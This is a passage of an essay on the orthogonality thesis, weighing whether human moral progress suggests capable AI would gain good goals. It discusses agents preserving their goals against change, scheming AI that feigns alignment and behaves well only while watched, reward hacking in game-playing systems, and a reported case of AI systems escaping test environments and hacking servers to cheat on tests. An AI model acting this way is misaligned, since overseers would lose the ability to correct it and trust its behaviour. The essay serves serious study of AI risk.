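Vagueness is more of a problem, even for an agent whose goal seems clear. One commenter on Arbital asks whether a paperclip maximizer might take liberties with the definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together. Its designers would have defined a paperclip using their own concepts, and a more intelligent agent may end up with different ones. In the comments on *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor compares this to having a map of a house and then discovering more rooms, connected in other ways. You can stretch the old map to fit, but there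 may be no uniquely right way to do it. So an agent's goal could change somewhat as its picture of the world improves, but nothing about this process makes the goal more likely to move towards human welfare.

An agent with many vague goals could change in all four ways, and it can be impossible to say where it stops clarifying a value and starts replacing it. A man who wants the best for "his people" might apply the phrase first to his village, then to his country and eventually to everyone, without deciding to want something new. Humans are agents of this sort, so although their history contains a great deal of revision, very little of it clearly shows someone reasoning from one final goal to an unrelated one.

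### Why an agent might keep a bad goal

The main argument that a capable agent would keep its goals is that it would use its current goals to judge any change to them. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can rewrite its own goal and considers pursuing human welfare instead. Since it hasn't switched yet, it compares the futures with and without the switch by the number of paperclips in each. It predicts that if it switched, it would use its steel to build hospitals and there would be fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

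If U is the agent's present goal, it keeps U whenever

E[U | keep U] > E[U | switch to V],

where E[U | …] is how well it expects U to turn out. The new goal V matters only as something that would affect the agent's later behaviour. The agent never asks how good V is by V's own standard or by anyone else's.

Bostrom calls an agent's interest in keeping its final goals "goal-content integrity", and thinks it is in a sense more basic than an interest in survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy if the others share its final goals.

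Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he doesn't want anyone murdered. The better he understands the pill, the more firmly he will refuse it. If a paperclip maximizer refuses to become kind for the same reason, it can keep its goal without any failure of reflection, and thinking clearly will strengthen its refusal. In Dung's more everyday example, you want your football team to win. Losing that desire would be bad for the team, because you might go and play for the other side.

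This argument may seem to imply that nobody would ever change their mind about anything. Someone who believes the sky is green could say they don't want to start believing it is blue, because then they would be wrong. Yudkowsky replies that beliefs and goals differ in what an agent can gain by letting them change. If you think the sky is probably green but might be blue, your plans will go better if you look up and believe what you see. A paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to let what it sees decide whether it goes on wanting paperclips, because it wouldn't expect to get more paperclips that way.

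The reply is good, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Some people want to do whatever is right but are unsure what that is. They have as much reason to investigate morality as the person looking at the sky has to look up. If the Bristol merchant was like this, giving up slavery was more like correcting a belief than taking Gandhi's pill, and his deepest goal never changed.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors raised a related objection with Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk. Lindenfors asked why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls answering that if it did, its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize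 paperclips. He admits that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that an agent can have maximizing paperclips as a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

The Arbital commenter who asked about static electricity also objects that the Gandhi example shows only that agents will try to preserve their preferences, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples might want to keep those preferences, even though they would make it harder for the agent to gain power. Perhaps some other goals would also limit an agent, in less obvious ways.

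Yudkowsky's answer relies on mathematical work on "tiling agents", which build or become new versions of themselves without losing their goals. By early 2017, researchers had fully described such agents and had found nothing that made some goals harder to preserve than others. But the agents were far too slow to be practical, because their computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects every AI to end up valuing all sapient life has to claim that someone could make these designs efficient for kind goals but never for paperclips, which would be a strange discovery. Still, a design that no real computer could run is weak evidence about how efficient a real paperclip maximizer would be.

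### Exceptions and drift

Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes change its final goals on purpose, for instance to make its promises credible. In Häggström's example, an AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a less powerful paperclip maximizer and reads its source code. The AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer calculates that accepting will lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

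This is a real change of final goal, and only an intelligent agent would understand why to make it. But the paperclip maximizer hasn't learned that ecosystems matter. If the stronger AI had wanted paperclips, it could have used the same kind of threat to make a conservationist give up on ecosystems. The outcome depends on which agent is stronger. Some moral progress happened in a similar way, as when Britain pressed other countries to give up the slave trade, and such progress isn't evidence that reflection improves goals.

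Unlike Gandhi in the example, people are often careless with their goals. Bostrom says we "often seem happy to let our final goals and values drift", and suggests that this may be because we don't know exactly what they are. Someone who takes up painting at fifty and finds that it matters more than their career may have learned what they wanted all along. In that case, only their beliefs about their goals have changed.

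Bostrom points out that even people who choose to have a child, knowing that it will change what they care about, may be serving a goal they already had. They may want to become a person who cares about someone else for their own sake, or they may want the experience of being a parent, which includes coming to love the child. He adds that people with inconsistent goals may change some of them to reduce the inconsistency.

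Human goals drift, so intelligence doesn't guarantee stable ones. This doesn't refute the strong form, which requires only that some agents with strange goals pursue those goals as well as agents paid to do so. Yudkowsky's strong form would still hold if most minds drifted but a well-designed paperclip maximizer didn't.

### Stepping outside the task

Müller and Cannon think the usual case for worrying about superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept orthogonality for "instrumental intelligence", the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But they argue that an AI that could take over the world would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and consider what else matters.

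Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Neither thought is about where to put the next stone. Yet the same people don't expect it to realize that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about banks and power supplies wouldn't also think about ethics.

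Müller and Cannon say a defender of orthogonality has four possible answers. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or able to but never do it. They might reflect but never revise their goals, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and thinks it sometimes would. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with. But he thinks it would rarely or never revise them, except in special cases such as the threat about Mount Kebnekaise. In response to the claim that the Go program can't have certain thoughts, he distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, but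 only because that's false. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", and killing everyone wouldn't affect the number of victories, the program will correctly conclude that killing everyone wouldn't be bad.

Müller and Cannon obviously don't mean that by "bad", and Häggström accepts that his reasoning would mostly fail if there were moral truths that every intelligent agent would discover and obey, though he doubts that there are. If there are none, the distinction between thinking about banks and thinking about ethics isn't arbitrary. The program thinks about banks because money could help it win, but it has no other standard by which to conclude that winning doesn't matter.

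Müller and Cannon's own examples fit this reply. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who follows orders, and general intelligence to an army's commander, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But the commander never asks whether the war is worth winning. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess, but that adult already cared more about the child's enjoyment than about the game. Both people are good at deciding which of their existing goals matters most at the moment. A closer parallel to the paperclip maximizer would be a commander who cared only about victory and became a pacifist by thinking harder about strategy.

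Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence will probably be able to reconsider its goals, but that an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to use that ability to become moral. The merchant who gave up his shares did have a reason, because he already hated cruelty and wanted to treat others as he would like them to treat him.

Häggström goes further and suggests human flexibility may be a symptom of confusion. We have so little insight into what we ultimately want that we try one goal after another until something feels right, and other people can easily influence us. A superintelligence with a clear goal would not have this trouble. He says the closest human equivalent to its single-mindedness is a heroin addict who robs his own mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison is odd for someone who thinks flexibility is the defect, since many addicts desperately wish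 they wanted something else. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, though, those addicts have other values from which to criticize their craving.

### Whether intelligence needs good values

Dung thinks that appealing to reflection or moral truth is the wrong way to challenge the orthogonality thesis. A critic should instead show that an agent can't have or learn certain abilities unless it has particular final goals. That would directly threaten the strong form of the thesis, because an agent without those goals would be less capable.

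In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning how the world works and learning to respond to what matters ethically. An infant depends on other people for everything, so it can't predict its world without learning what they want and believe, how things look to them, and which of them it can trust. By the age of three or four, children will question a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or harmful. Perhaps an AI that learned about the world in a similar way would also acquire an ethical sense that, unlike one engineers added to a finished intelligence, nobody could remove without damaging the rest of its mind.

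Railton supports this with research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble paying attention, restraining their impulses and picturing what could go badly wrong for themselves as well as others. This makes it hard for them to stick to long-term plans, unlike the brilliant, controlled psychopaths often seen in films.

However, it doesn't show that indifference to other people causes these problems, since something else may cause both. Railton also mentions an awkward exception, people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who exploit others and can be intelligent and successful for a long time. He replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. In experiments where players have to decide whether to trust each other, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the strategy that economists call rational. No known community plays that way as a rule,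 and the communities that are best at working together depart from it the most. Similarly, self-driving cars that share what they learn will become safer much faster than cars that don't.

This is a strong argument that intelligent agents should cooperate, but an agent can cooperate because doing so serves its own goals. A paperclip maximizer would share its driving data if it expected to get safer lorries in return, and it could stop as soon as it no longer needed anyone else's data. Yudkowsky makes the same reply to people who say an agent without curiosity would be bad at science. He argues that if you can see that curiosity helps to make paperclips, a more intelligent agent can see it too, and it will do the research. Railton thinks a superintelligence should see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but that depends on what people have to offer it.

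Communities that cooperate well can also treat outsiders badly. British merchants, shipbuilders and scientists in the eighteenth century shared knowledge and honoured contracts while their country ran one of the world's largest slave trades. Even if Railton is right that nobody can learn much without some concern for others, that concern need not extend to everyone. An agent might also need it only while learning. The strong form of the thesis would survive if someone could then remove the concern, or copy the agent's knowledge into another agent that cares less about others.

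*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a different argument against the paperclip maximizer, that an agent with a single goal could not cope with the world. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts perhaps 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and real life has no fixed number of moves, so an intelligent agent has to ignore nearly everything. Living things use their values to do this. An animal spits out a bitter berry without working out what the berry would do to its descendants, and its eyes pick out food and danger from the background. On this view, values determine what is relevant to an agent, so one that judged everything by its effect on paperclips could not narrow down what to consider. It would have to consider termites, then replace its wooden beams with metal and consider rust, then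 replace the metal with concrete and consider how concrete decays. People manage because they have many values that limit one another. A hungry person forgets about losing weight, then forgets about food on hearing a twig snap.

The calculations show only that no agent can consider every possibility. Chess programs don't, and they still beat the best human players, even though they are designed only to win. They learn from past wins which moves are worth considering. A paperclip maximizer could learn rules of thumb in the same way, such as not building things out of wood. A person paid to make paperclips would face the same endless list of possible problems, such as termites and rust, so it isn't clear why the list should be worse for an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake.

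The argument has some merit, because it may take less computation for an agent to fear fire than to calculate every time how fire affects the paperclip supply. Natural selection produced creatures that fear fire and love their children, and almost none of them care about the number of their descendants as such. If the most efficient minds all turn out to have many separate fears and attachments, an agent with only one goal will be at a disadvantage, and the strong form may be false. But an agent with many values can still have bad ones, as did many slaveholders who were curious, careful, proud and devoted to their families.

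### Humans and machines

People revise goals that seem final, so anyone who thinks a superintelligence wouldn't has to explain the difference. Dung offers two explanations. The first is that our real final goals are biological drives, such as the drives for food and air. We don't reason ourselves out of needing to eat, so in this respect we are like the paperclip maximizer.

This doesn't fit the history very well. A hunger striker still gets hungry, as Dung would expect, but also cares about something more than food. It's hard to believe that people campaigned for decades against the slave trade only to satisfy biological drives. The view is more plausible if sympathy counts as a drive. In that case, people became kinder without changing biologically because they already had sympathy, which a machine might lack.

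Dung's other explanation is a concession. Intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI systems but not in human beings. In reinforcement learning, the designers choose what to reward, and the system can become very good at earning almost any reward they choose. Some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. No amount of skill at collecting points made them reconsider. Dung takes this as some reason to think that such a system's goals come from a source that has nothing to do with its intelligence. (Yudkowsky and Soares would be more cautious, since they expect training to produce preferences that nobody chose.)

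If Dung is right, moral progress could be, as it appears to be, a case of intelligent beings improving their own goals, and still provide little evidence about machines. But his evidence is limited, because a system that can play only one video game isn't intelligent enough to reconsider its goals. Dung himself leaves open whether training on almost any reward could produce the abilities of a superintelligence, or whether learning to handle the real world limits what goals a system can have.

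### Where changing goals might end up

To picture the disagreement, Häggström suggests treating all possible goals as points in a space, an idea he credits to Stuart Armstrong. As an agent reflects, learns and rewrites itself, its goal moves through the space and may eventually settle. If orthogonality is right, the goal could settle almost anywhere. If there is a moral truth that every intelligent agent discovers and obeys, all agents' goals end up at the same point. Goals might also never settle.

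One of the many possibilities in between is that there are a handful of end points, each reached from its own region of starting points, much as rain falling on a mountain range drains to different seas depending on where it lands. An AI's builders could then not give it any goal they liked and expect that goal to last. They would have to find out which end points were good and make sure that the AI started in a region that led to one of them.

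The human record fits several of these pictures. Nearly worldwide agreement that slavery is wrong is what one would expect if all societies eventually reached the same moral views. The growing differences between countries on divorce and obedience suggest that societies will settle on different views, or that some are moving toward the same views faster than others. Moral opinion is still changing everywhere, so endless change can't be ruled out.

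Even complete agreement among humans wouldn't show that reflection leads every mind to the same values, because human minds are so similar to begin with. Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem about as different as two people can be, but someone looking at their brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose. Humans could therefore all reach the same values while a mind that started out wanting to make paperclips reached different ones. To learn where reflection leads minds that start with very different goals, we would have to observe such minds.

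Three centuries of human history count against the idea that human goals stay where they start, unless nearly all the change was in beliefs and institutions. But the strong form of the thesis doesn't require human goals to stay fixed. It would be undermined if every efficient agent that started with the goal of making paperclips moved away from it, and this history can't show that because no one in it started with that goal.

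### Paul Christiano's doubts

Other reasons to doubt the strong form don't depend on moral progress. In his comments on Arbital, Paul Christiano says that the only robust argument for it is that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. That argument doesn't address efficiency, which is what matters when computers cost money.

He suggests several ways in which some goals might take more effort to maintain than others. For example, a powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which may become good at spreading themselves instead of serving the agent's goal. An agent that cares about something in particular has to keep suppressing these processes, while one that doesn't mind what it turns into can save that effort and let them compete. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues similarly that competition would leave agents with "neither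 human morality nor paperclips".

Another possibility is that some useful algorithms are naturally suited to controlling what an agent senses, such as a reward signal. Directing them at the outside world instead might use a constant share of the agent's resources. Complex goals may also require slightly more resources than simple ones. If an agent devotes only a billionth of its memory to describing its goal, the goal can't shape what happens in very small parts of the agent, and the more complex the goal, the larger those parts will be.

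Christiano didn't expect a small handicap to matter much. He imagined two projects racing to take over the world, where luck alone can easily make one project twice as productive as the other. A project with a 5 per cent handicap would still win about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap would matter more in a longer race or with more competitors. But after taking his other views into account, he put the overall loss at tenths of a per cent, which he called "regrettable but far from catastrophic". He worried more that people would guess that one approach to AI is a tenth as effective as another when it is really a millionth as effective.

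Christiano thinks most of the plausible ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news, "perhaps very bad news". According to Arbital, he gives some weight to the possibility that powerful agents could keep only certain goals as they reflected and rewrote themselves, and that goals friendly to humans might not be among them. An agent that retrains parts of itself can easily check whether a new part increases some number it senses, but it is much harder to check whether the part still cares about people. So an agent that began with good goals could lose them as it improved itself.

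## What moral progress says about the goals capable agents will probably have

Many people who appeal to moral progress accept that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist but don't expect anyone to build one. Scott Aaronson, for example, accepts the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis but rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version". He makes this argument in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a blog post he wrote in 2023 while spending a year on AI safety at OpenAI. He doesn't define the practically relevant version precisely, but it concerns the minds that people are likely to build.

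### Aaronson's argument

His reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the practical version is true, education makes people better at getting what they want but doesn't improve what they want.
2. Education has improved what people want. It has widened their sympathies and led to the abolition of slavery, the emancipation of women and individual rights.
3. So the practical version is false.

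The conclusion follows only for people. To apply it to machines, Aaronson has to add the premise that learning would change a machine's goals in much the same way.

He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", meaning that intelligence and goals are not quite at right angles, and he doesn't claim that the link between them is strong. The name is a joke, but statistics can make it exact. When statisticians represent two quantities as arrows, the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. An angle of 90 degrees means no correlation, 80 degrees means a correlation of 0.17, and 60 degrees means 0.5. The strongest link Carl found between Americans' verbal intelligence and their liberal views, about 0.32, corresponds to an angle of 71 degrees. The strict independence version requires exactly 90 degrees, so even a very weak correlation would refute it.

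Aaronson's opponents need not accept the first premise. In the comments on his post, Joshua Zelinsky points out that someone can think education improves people because of how human brains typically work, without thinking it would improve every kind of mind. Another commenter adds that knowledge can be good in itself and still do harm when the wrong people have it. Aaronson grants this second point, but says that a believer in orthogonality would have to ask what people want before deciding whether educating them is useful.

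In extreme cases, people already ask whether a particular person should have particular knowledge. Aaronson himself says the world would have been better if A. Q. Khan, who helped Pakistan build nuclear weapons, had never learned how. A government can teach every child to read and still keep its bomb designs secret without relying on a theory about all possible minds.

### Kindness and good judgement

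Tom Bouely, another commenter, thinks the thesis is basically right even about people. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson made major contributions to statistics and campaigned for eugenics. The chemist Fritz Haber developed poison gas for the German army in the First World War. In the Second World War, talented engineers built rockets for Hitler with slave labour from concentration camps. Bouely adds that many brilliant professors bully their students.

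A list of clever villains can't refute a correlation between intelligence and morality, because correlations allow exceptions. But Aaronson concedes more than he needs to in his reply. He says that, in his experience, "kindliness" has no correlation with education or intelligence. He thinks they correlate instead with the ability to make morally justified decisions in unfamiliar situations.

This is close to Myers and Everett's distinction between moral motivation and moral competence. If educated people are no kinder but judge new cases better, education may mainly have taught them how to act on concern they already had. A doctor who learns that bleeding patients harms them will treat them better without caring about them any more. Good judgement also takes motivation, since someone who sees that the right choice would go against their own interests still has to want to make it. But concern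 for others is the final goal that matters most here, and Aaronson doesn't think education improves it.

One commenter draws a gloomy conclusion from the correlation Aaronson sees between intelligence and goodness. People who study hard may tend to become better people along the way, but AI offers the benefits of study to people who haven't done any, so the cruel and the lazy can argue, write and plan as well as the most thoughtful people alive. The stronger the natural link between intelligence and goodness, the more protection we would lose when anyone can get intelligence from AI.

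### The Second World War as a test

Aaronson also calls the Second World War a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted cleverer and more thoughtful people. Many of the scientists who built weapons and broke codes for the Allies were Jewish, and some had fled Europe. He says this is perhaps his best reason for optimism.

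Germany's defeat is a poor test. One commenter objects that the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany, even though Stalin had spent years purging intellectuals. Another points out that Germany had taken on empires that controlled most of the world's surface, and that it had lost a very similar war in 1918, before Nazism existed. The atomic bomb, the refugees' most famous achievement, played no part in Germany's defeat, because Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb was tested.

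Even if the refugees had decided the war, this would support Aaronson's claim that decency attracted talent, but the question is whether talent produces decency. Jewish physicists left Germany because the Nazis dismissed them from their posts and threatened their lives. Anyone would want to escape from that, whatever their morals, and emigrating changed neither the physicists' intelligence nor their morals.

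The argument also depends on Aaronson's choice of a war that an unusually clear villain lost. In the colonial wars of the previous four centuries, the side with better ships, guns and administration usually won, and it often went on to enslave or dispossess the losers. If wars test whether capability goes with good goals, those wars count as well.

### The starting point

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that all of Aaronson's evidence comes from human beings, who share most of their emotions and desires and, in recent centuries, much of their culture. Learning might change an alien mind's goals too, he argued, but the direction of change would depend on where that mind began. He allows that a paperclip maximizer might reflect on itself, but he thinks there are many sets of goals that an agent could reflect on and decide to keep, and that a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to end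 up with one that is friendly to us.

The main objection to any argument from moral progress to machines is that learning about suffering gives an agent a reason to prevent it only if the agent already dislikes suffering. In the late 1780s, abolitionists published a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed hundreds of people packed side by side below deck. It horrified readers who had never thought much about the trade. A slave trader could have studied the same diagram to learn how to fit more people into his own ship. Both could learn the same facts from it, but only someone who already disliked suffering had a reason to sign a petition against the trade.

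As another commenter notes, an AI that mastered human moral philosophy could also invent and master any number of other value systems. It might understand the ethics of Kant, the Aztec priesthood and Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters equally well. Since it can't live by all of them, something other than understanding has to determine which, if any, it adopts.

Aaronson's best answer is that he expects a superintelligence to be something like GPT, the language model behind ChatGPT, rather than a machine that maximizes a single fixed goal. It would learn about the world and about what it ought to do "as part of the same package". A machine that learns from human books and conversations might start out with something like ordinary human concern rather than alien goals, and further learning could then improve its goals as it has improved ours.

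That is a reasonable hope, but it accepts Yudkowsky's principle. Aaronson is now saying that AI will have a good starting point, not that the starting point doesn't matter. A machine might also learn to describe human concern without acquiring it, and we can't tell from the history of abolition which will happen.

Aaronson answers the complaint that his evidence comes only from humans by saying that he has no other source when he is just sitting and thinking. He is much more pessimistic than Yudkowsky about how much anyone can learn about future AI that way. One commenter objects that this is a reason to be unsure, not to relax. Aaronson agrees that he is far from confident, and says that his analogies merely lower his estimate of the danger. In the post, he estimates a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. The commenter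 seems right to doubt that one species whose goals have somewhat improved can justify a figure that low.

### Aaronson in 2026

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, Aaronson said he would worry more if an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself over the internet and covered its tracks. He would also worry if AI systems were clearly heading for superhuman performance in a field where that would itself be a sign of danger. He thought mathematics might be one.

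Much of this has since happened. In August 2026, Aaronson noted on his blog (*Archive for the 'The Fate of Humanity' Category*) that several AI systems had escaped from their test environments and hacked into servers. He took some comfort from the fact that they did this to cheat on tests people had given them, not to pursue "strange goals of their own devising". A month later, after AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he himself had been wrong.

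He has therefore changed his mind about the danger, but it's less clear whether he has changed his mind about orthogonality, which he doesn't mention in either post. He could fear misaligned AI and still believe in the Pretty Large Angle Thesis without contradiction, since a weak tendency for intelligence to improve goals could easily fail to prevent disaster.

In 2024, Aaronson was still attracted to the idea that some moral truths are universal. In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, he suggests that all thriving civilizations might agree on the Golden Rule, just as they would agree that 5 is a prime number. He adds in the comments that he has never expressed confidence in moral realism and only wants to keep the possibility open. A civilization whose members constantly robbed one another might not last long, so those that thrive would tend to have some such rule. A single machine that nobody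 can rob has much less reason to follow it.

### How far human progress should move us

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the starting-point objection matters. Under hypothesis A, greater capability improves the goals of any agent. Under hypothesis B, it does so only for agents with human-like social motives, such as sympathy and a wish for respect. Suppose that, before looking at history, you give A a probability of 20 per cent and B the remaining 80.

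Then you learn that human beings have made moral progress. Hypothesis A predicted this with a probability of, say, 0.8. But humans have human-like social motives, so B predicted it too, with a probability of 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is

P(A | progress) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.16 / 0.72 ≈ 0.22.

So the entire history of moral progress raises the probability of A from 20 per cent to 22. Different numbers would give a different result, but the probability will change little whenever the two hypotheses make nearly the same prediction about humans. For the same reason, learning about more human societies won't change it much.

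Progress does count against a third hypothesis, C, that greater capability improves nobody's goals. Suppose you start with 20 per cent on A, 50 on B and 30 on C, and progress has a probability of only 0.2 under C, because something other than capability would have had to cause it. Learning of progress should then leave you with about 28 per cent on A, 61 on B and 11 on C. Most of the probability that C loses goes to B, and B offers no reassurance about a machine without social motives.

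To tell A from B, we would have to watch agents without such motives become more capable. Suppose the probability that their goals will improve is 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. If their goals did improve, the probability of A would rise from 22 per cent to about 70 per cent. If they didn't, it would fall to 6 per cent. A single good observation of this kind would be much stronger evidence than another century of human reform.

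That observation would be hard to make, though, because it requires measuring goals and not just behaviour. A clever agent with bad goals has good reason to behave well while anyone is watching. People with very little sympathy for others offer a partial test, since they are still human and live among people who reward kindness. If A is right, the cleverer and better educated among them should tend to start caring about other people for their own sake, and not merely get better at avoiding punishment.

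### A trend is not a safe level

Even if A is true and learning improves the goals of every kind of agent, we would still need to know how bad those goals are at the start and how quickly they improve. In the example of the 2,000 imaginary agents, highly capable agents were ten times as likely as the others to have decent goals, but 90 per cent of the highly capable ones still didn't. So moral progress can refute the independence version without refuting the default version.

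Greater capability also lets agents with bad goals do more harm, so average harm can rise even as bad goals become rarer. If half of all weak agents have bad goals and each of these does one unit of harm, the average harm per agent is 0.5. If only a fifth of stronger agents have bad goals but each of these does ten units, the average is 2. Something like this happened in the twentieth century, when many governments were more humane than those of the Middle Ages, but the worst ones killed people on a scale that no medieval king could have managed.

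How humans treat much less capable beings is evidence about the level of moral concern, rather than its trend. Factory farming is the obvious example. Concern for animals has grown, so the trend may be good here too, but that is little reassurance if more capable agents might treat us as we treat chickens.

The human record is also hard to use as a test of the default version, which is a forecast about agents to which nobody has successfully given good goals. Almost every person has had years of deliberate moral teaching. Parents tell children to share, schools punish bullies, and the Quakers expelled members who wouldn't free their slaves. If people have turned out fairly well, it may be because each generation worked hard to teach the next. Human history therefore can't show what becomes of a capable mind that nobody manages to teach, and an optimist can't count it as a case of good goals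 arising on their own.

### Counting goals

None of this shows that the default version is true, though its defenders are often very confident of it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals" and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like today's methods.

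One common argument for such a forecast is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence probably won't have one of those unless training favours them. Getting from that fraction to a probability requires treating all possible goals as about equally likely. But not knowing which goals a superintelligence will have doesn't make them equally likely, or even settle what to count.

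A standard example in philosophy is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If you know nothing else and treat all side lengths as equally likely, there is a 50 per cent chance that the next cube's side will be under half a metre. But you could just as well treat all volumes as equally likely, and then the chance is 12.5 per cent, because a cube with a half-metre side has a volume of one-eighth of a cubic metre. Goals are much harder to measure than cubes. "Make paperclips" might count as one goal, or as a million goals that differ in the permitted length of the wire.

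Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a narrower version of the argument. They criticize a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while it plans to gain power. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, while a non-schemer must have benign ones, so there are more possible schemers. This might seem to make scheming likely.

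Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, almost always fail on new data. Suppose a network has learned to label a set of photographs "cat" or "dog". There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand new photographs, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of those labellings gets even 90 per cent right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would almost certainly score below 90 per cent. But networks often do very well on new photographs, because training strongly favours some rules over others that fit the old photographs equally well.

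SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares such arguments to the creationist calculation that a working protein is extremely unlikely to arise from a random string of amino acids. Even if the calculation is correct, natural selection doesn't pick strings at random. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give an example much like Garfinkel's cars and steering wheels. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to build them.

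These criticisms succeed against the bare count, but they don't show that AI will have good goals, because each example depends on a process that favours the rare result. Natural selection favours working proteins, and engineers can see whether an aeroplane flies. Early neural networks often did fail on new photographs, and researchers learned to prevent this partly by testing them on photographs left out of training. It is much harder to test an AI for a goal that it will act on only when it is powerful enough to get away with it. Optimists and pessimists both need to show that training favours the kind of goals they predict.

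### Evolution as a precedent

A better argument for the default version is that training adjusts a system according to its behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. An AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants high marks for seeming to help them will act the same way as long as someone is giving marks. The argument depends less on the number of possible goals than on these two AIs getting the same marks.

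Yudkowsky and Soares add an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to have more surviving descendants, but it produced people who like sugar, music and their friends, and who use contraception, rather than people who care about having descendants above all else. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that such an analogy is no substitute for evidence about AI, and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory.

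The objection has force, but it applies just as much to arguments from moral progress. Both kinds of argument draw conclusions about machines from how one species developed, and they rely on some of the same facts. A Quaker who gave up a fortune to free strangers is an example of moral progress, but also of a human pursuing something other than the reproductive success that natural selection favors.

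We are glad he was faulty because we share his values, not the engineer's. But the people who build an AI are in the engineer's position. If their machine's goals also move away from what its training rewarded, they can't assume they will admire the new ones. Moral progress is an encouraging example of goals changing as minds learn, but it also suggests that fixing a machine's goals in advance may be hard.

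### Convergence on the right values

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask a related question about future decision-makers. In a summary of their essay, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, they discuss whether these people and institutions will reach "widespread, accurate, and motivational" moral convergence. Under such convergence, most of them would avoid every major moral mistake and want to bring about good outcomes.

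The relevant motive is what philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. A woman who wants to help refugees wants something good, but she wants the good *de dicto* only if she wants to do whatever turns out to be good, and would switch to another cause if she learned that it mattered more. An abolitionist who simply hated cruelty to slaves could do enormous good without this general motive, so his success is only weak evidence that people will act on moral truths, whatever those turn out to be.

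In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether existing moral agreement and past moral progress are reasons for optimism about moral convergence. They reject both reasons, and they don't expect such convergence even under reasonably good conditions.

Their standard is very demanding, which makes past progress less useful as a guide. A society can abolish slavery, give women the vote and still make a disastrous mistake about animals. Suppose there are ten major moral questions and future decision-makers have a 90 per cent chance of getting each right. If their answers are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. It would be higher if people who answered one question well tended to answer the others well, as Huemer's account of a single liberal trend suggests they might.

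One could therefore agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse and still reject the default version, because an AI might fall well short of the best possible values and still be decent enough to live with. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking about a future in which humans may know far more than they do now and many decision-makers may start out with ordinary human sympathies. If past progress is a poor reason to expect even these people to arrive at the right values, it is a worse reason to expect it of machines that might start without those sympathies.

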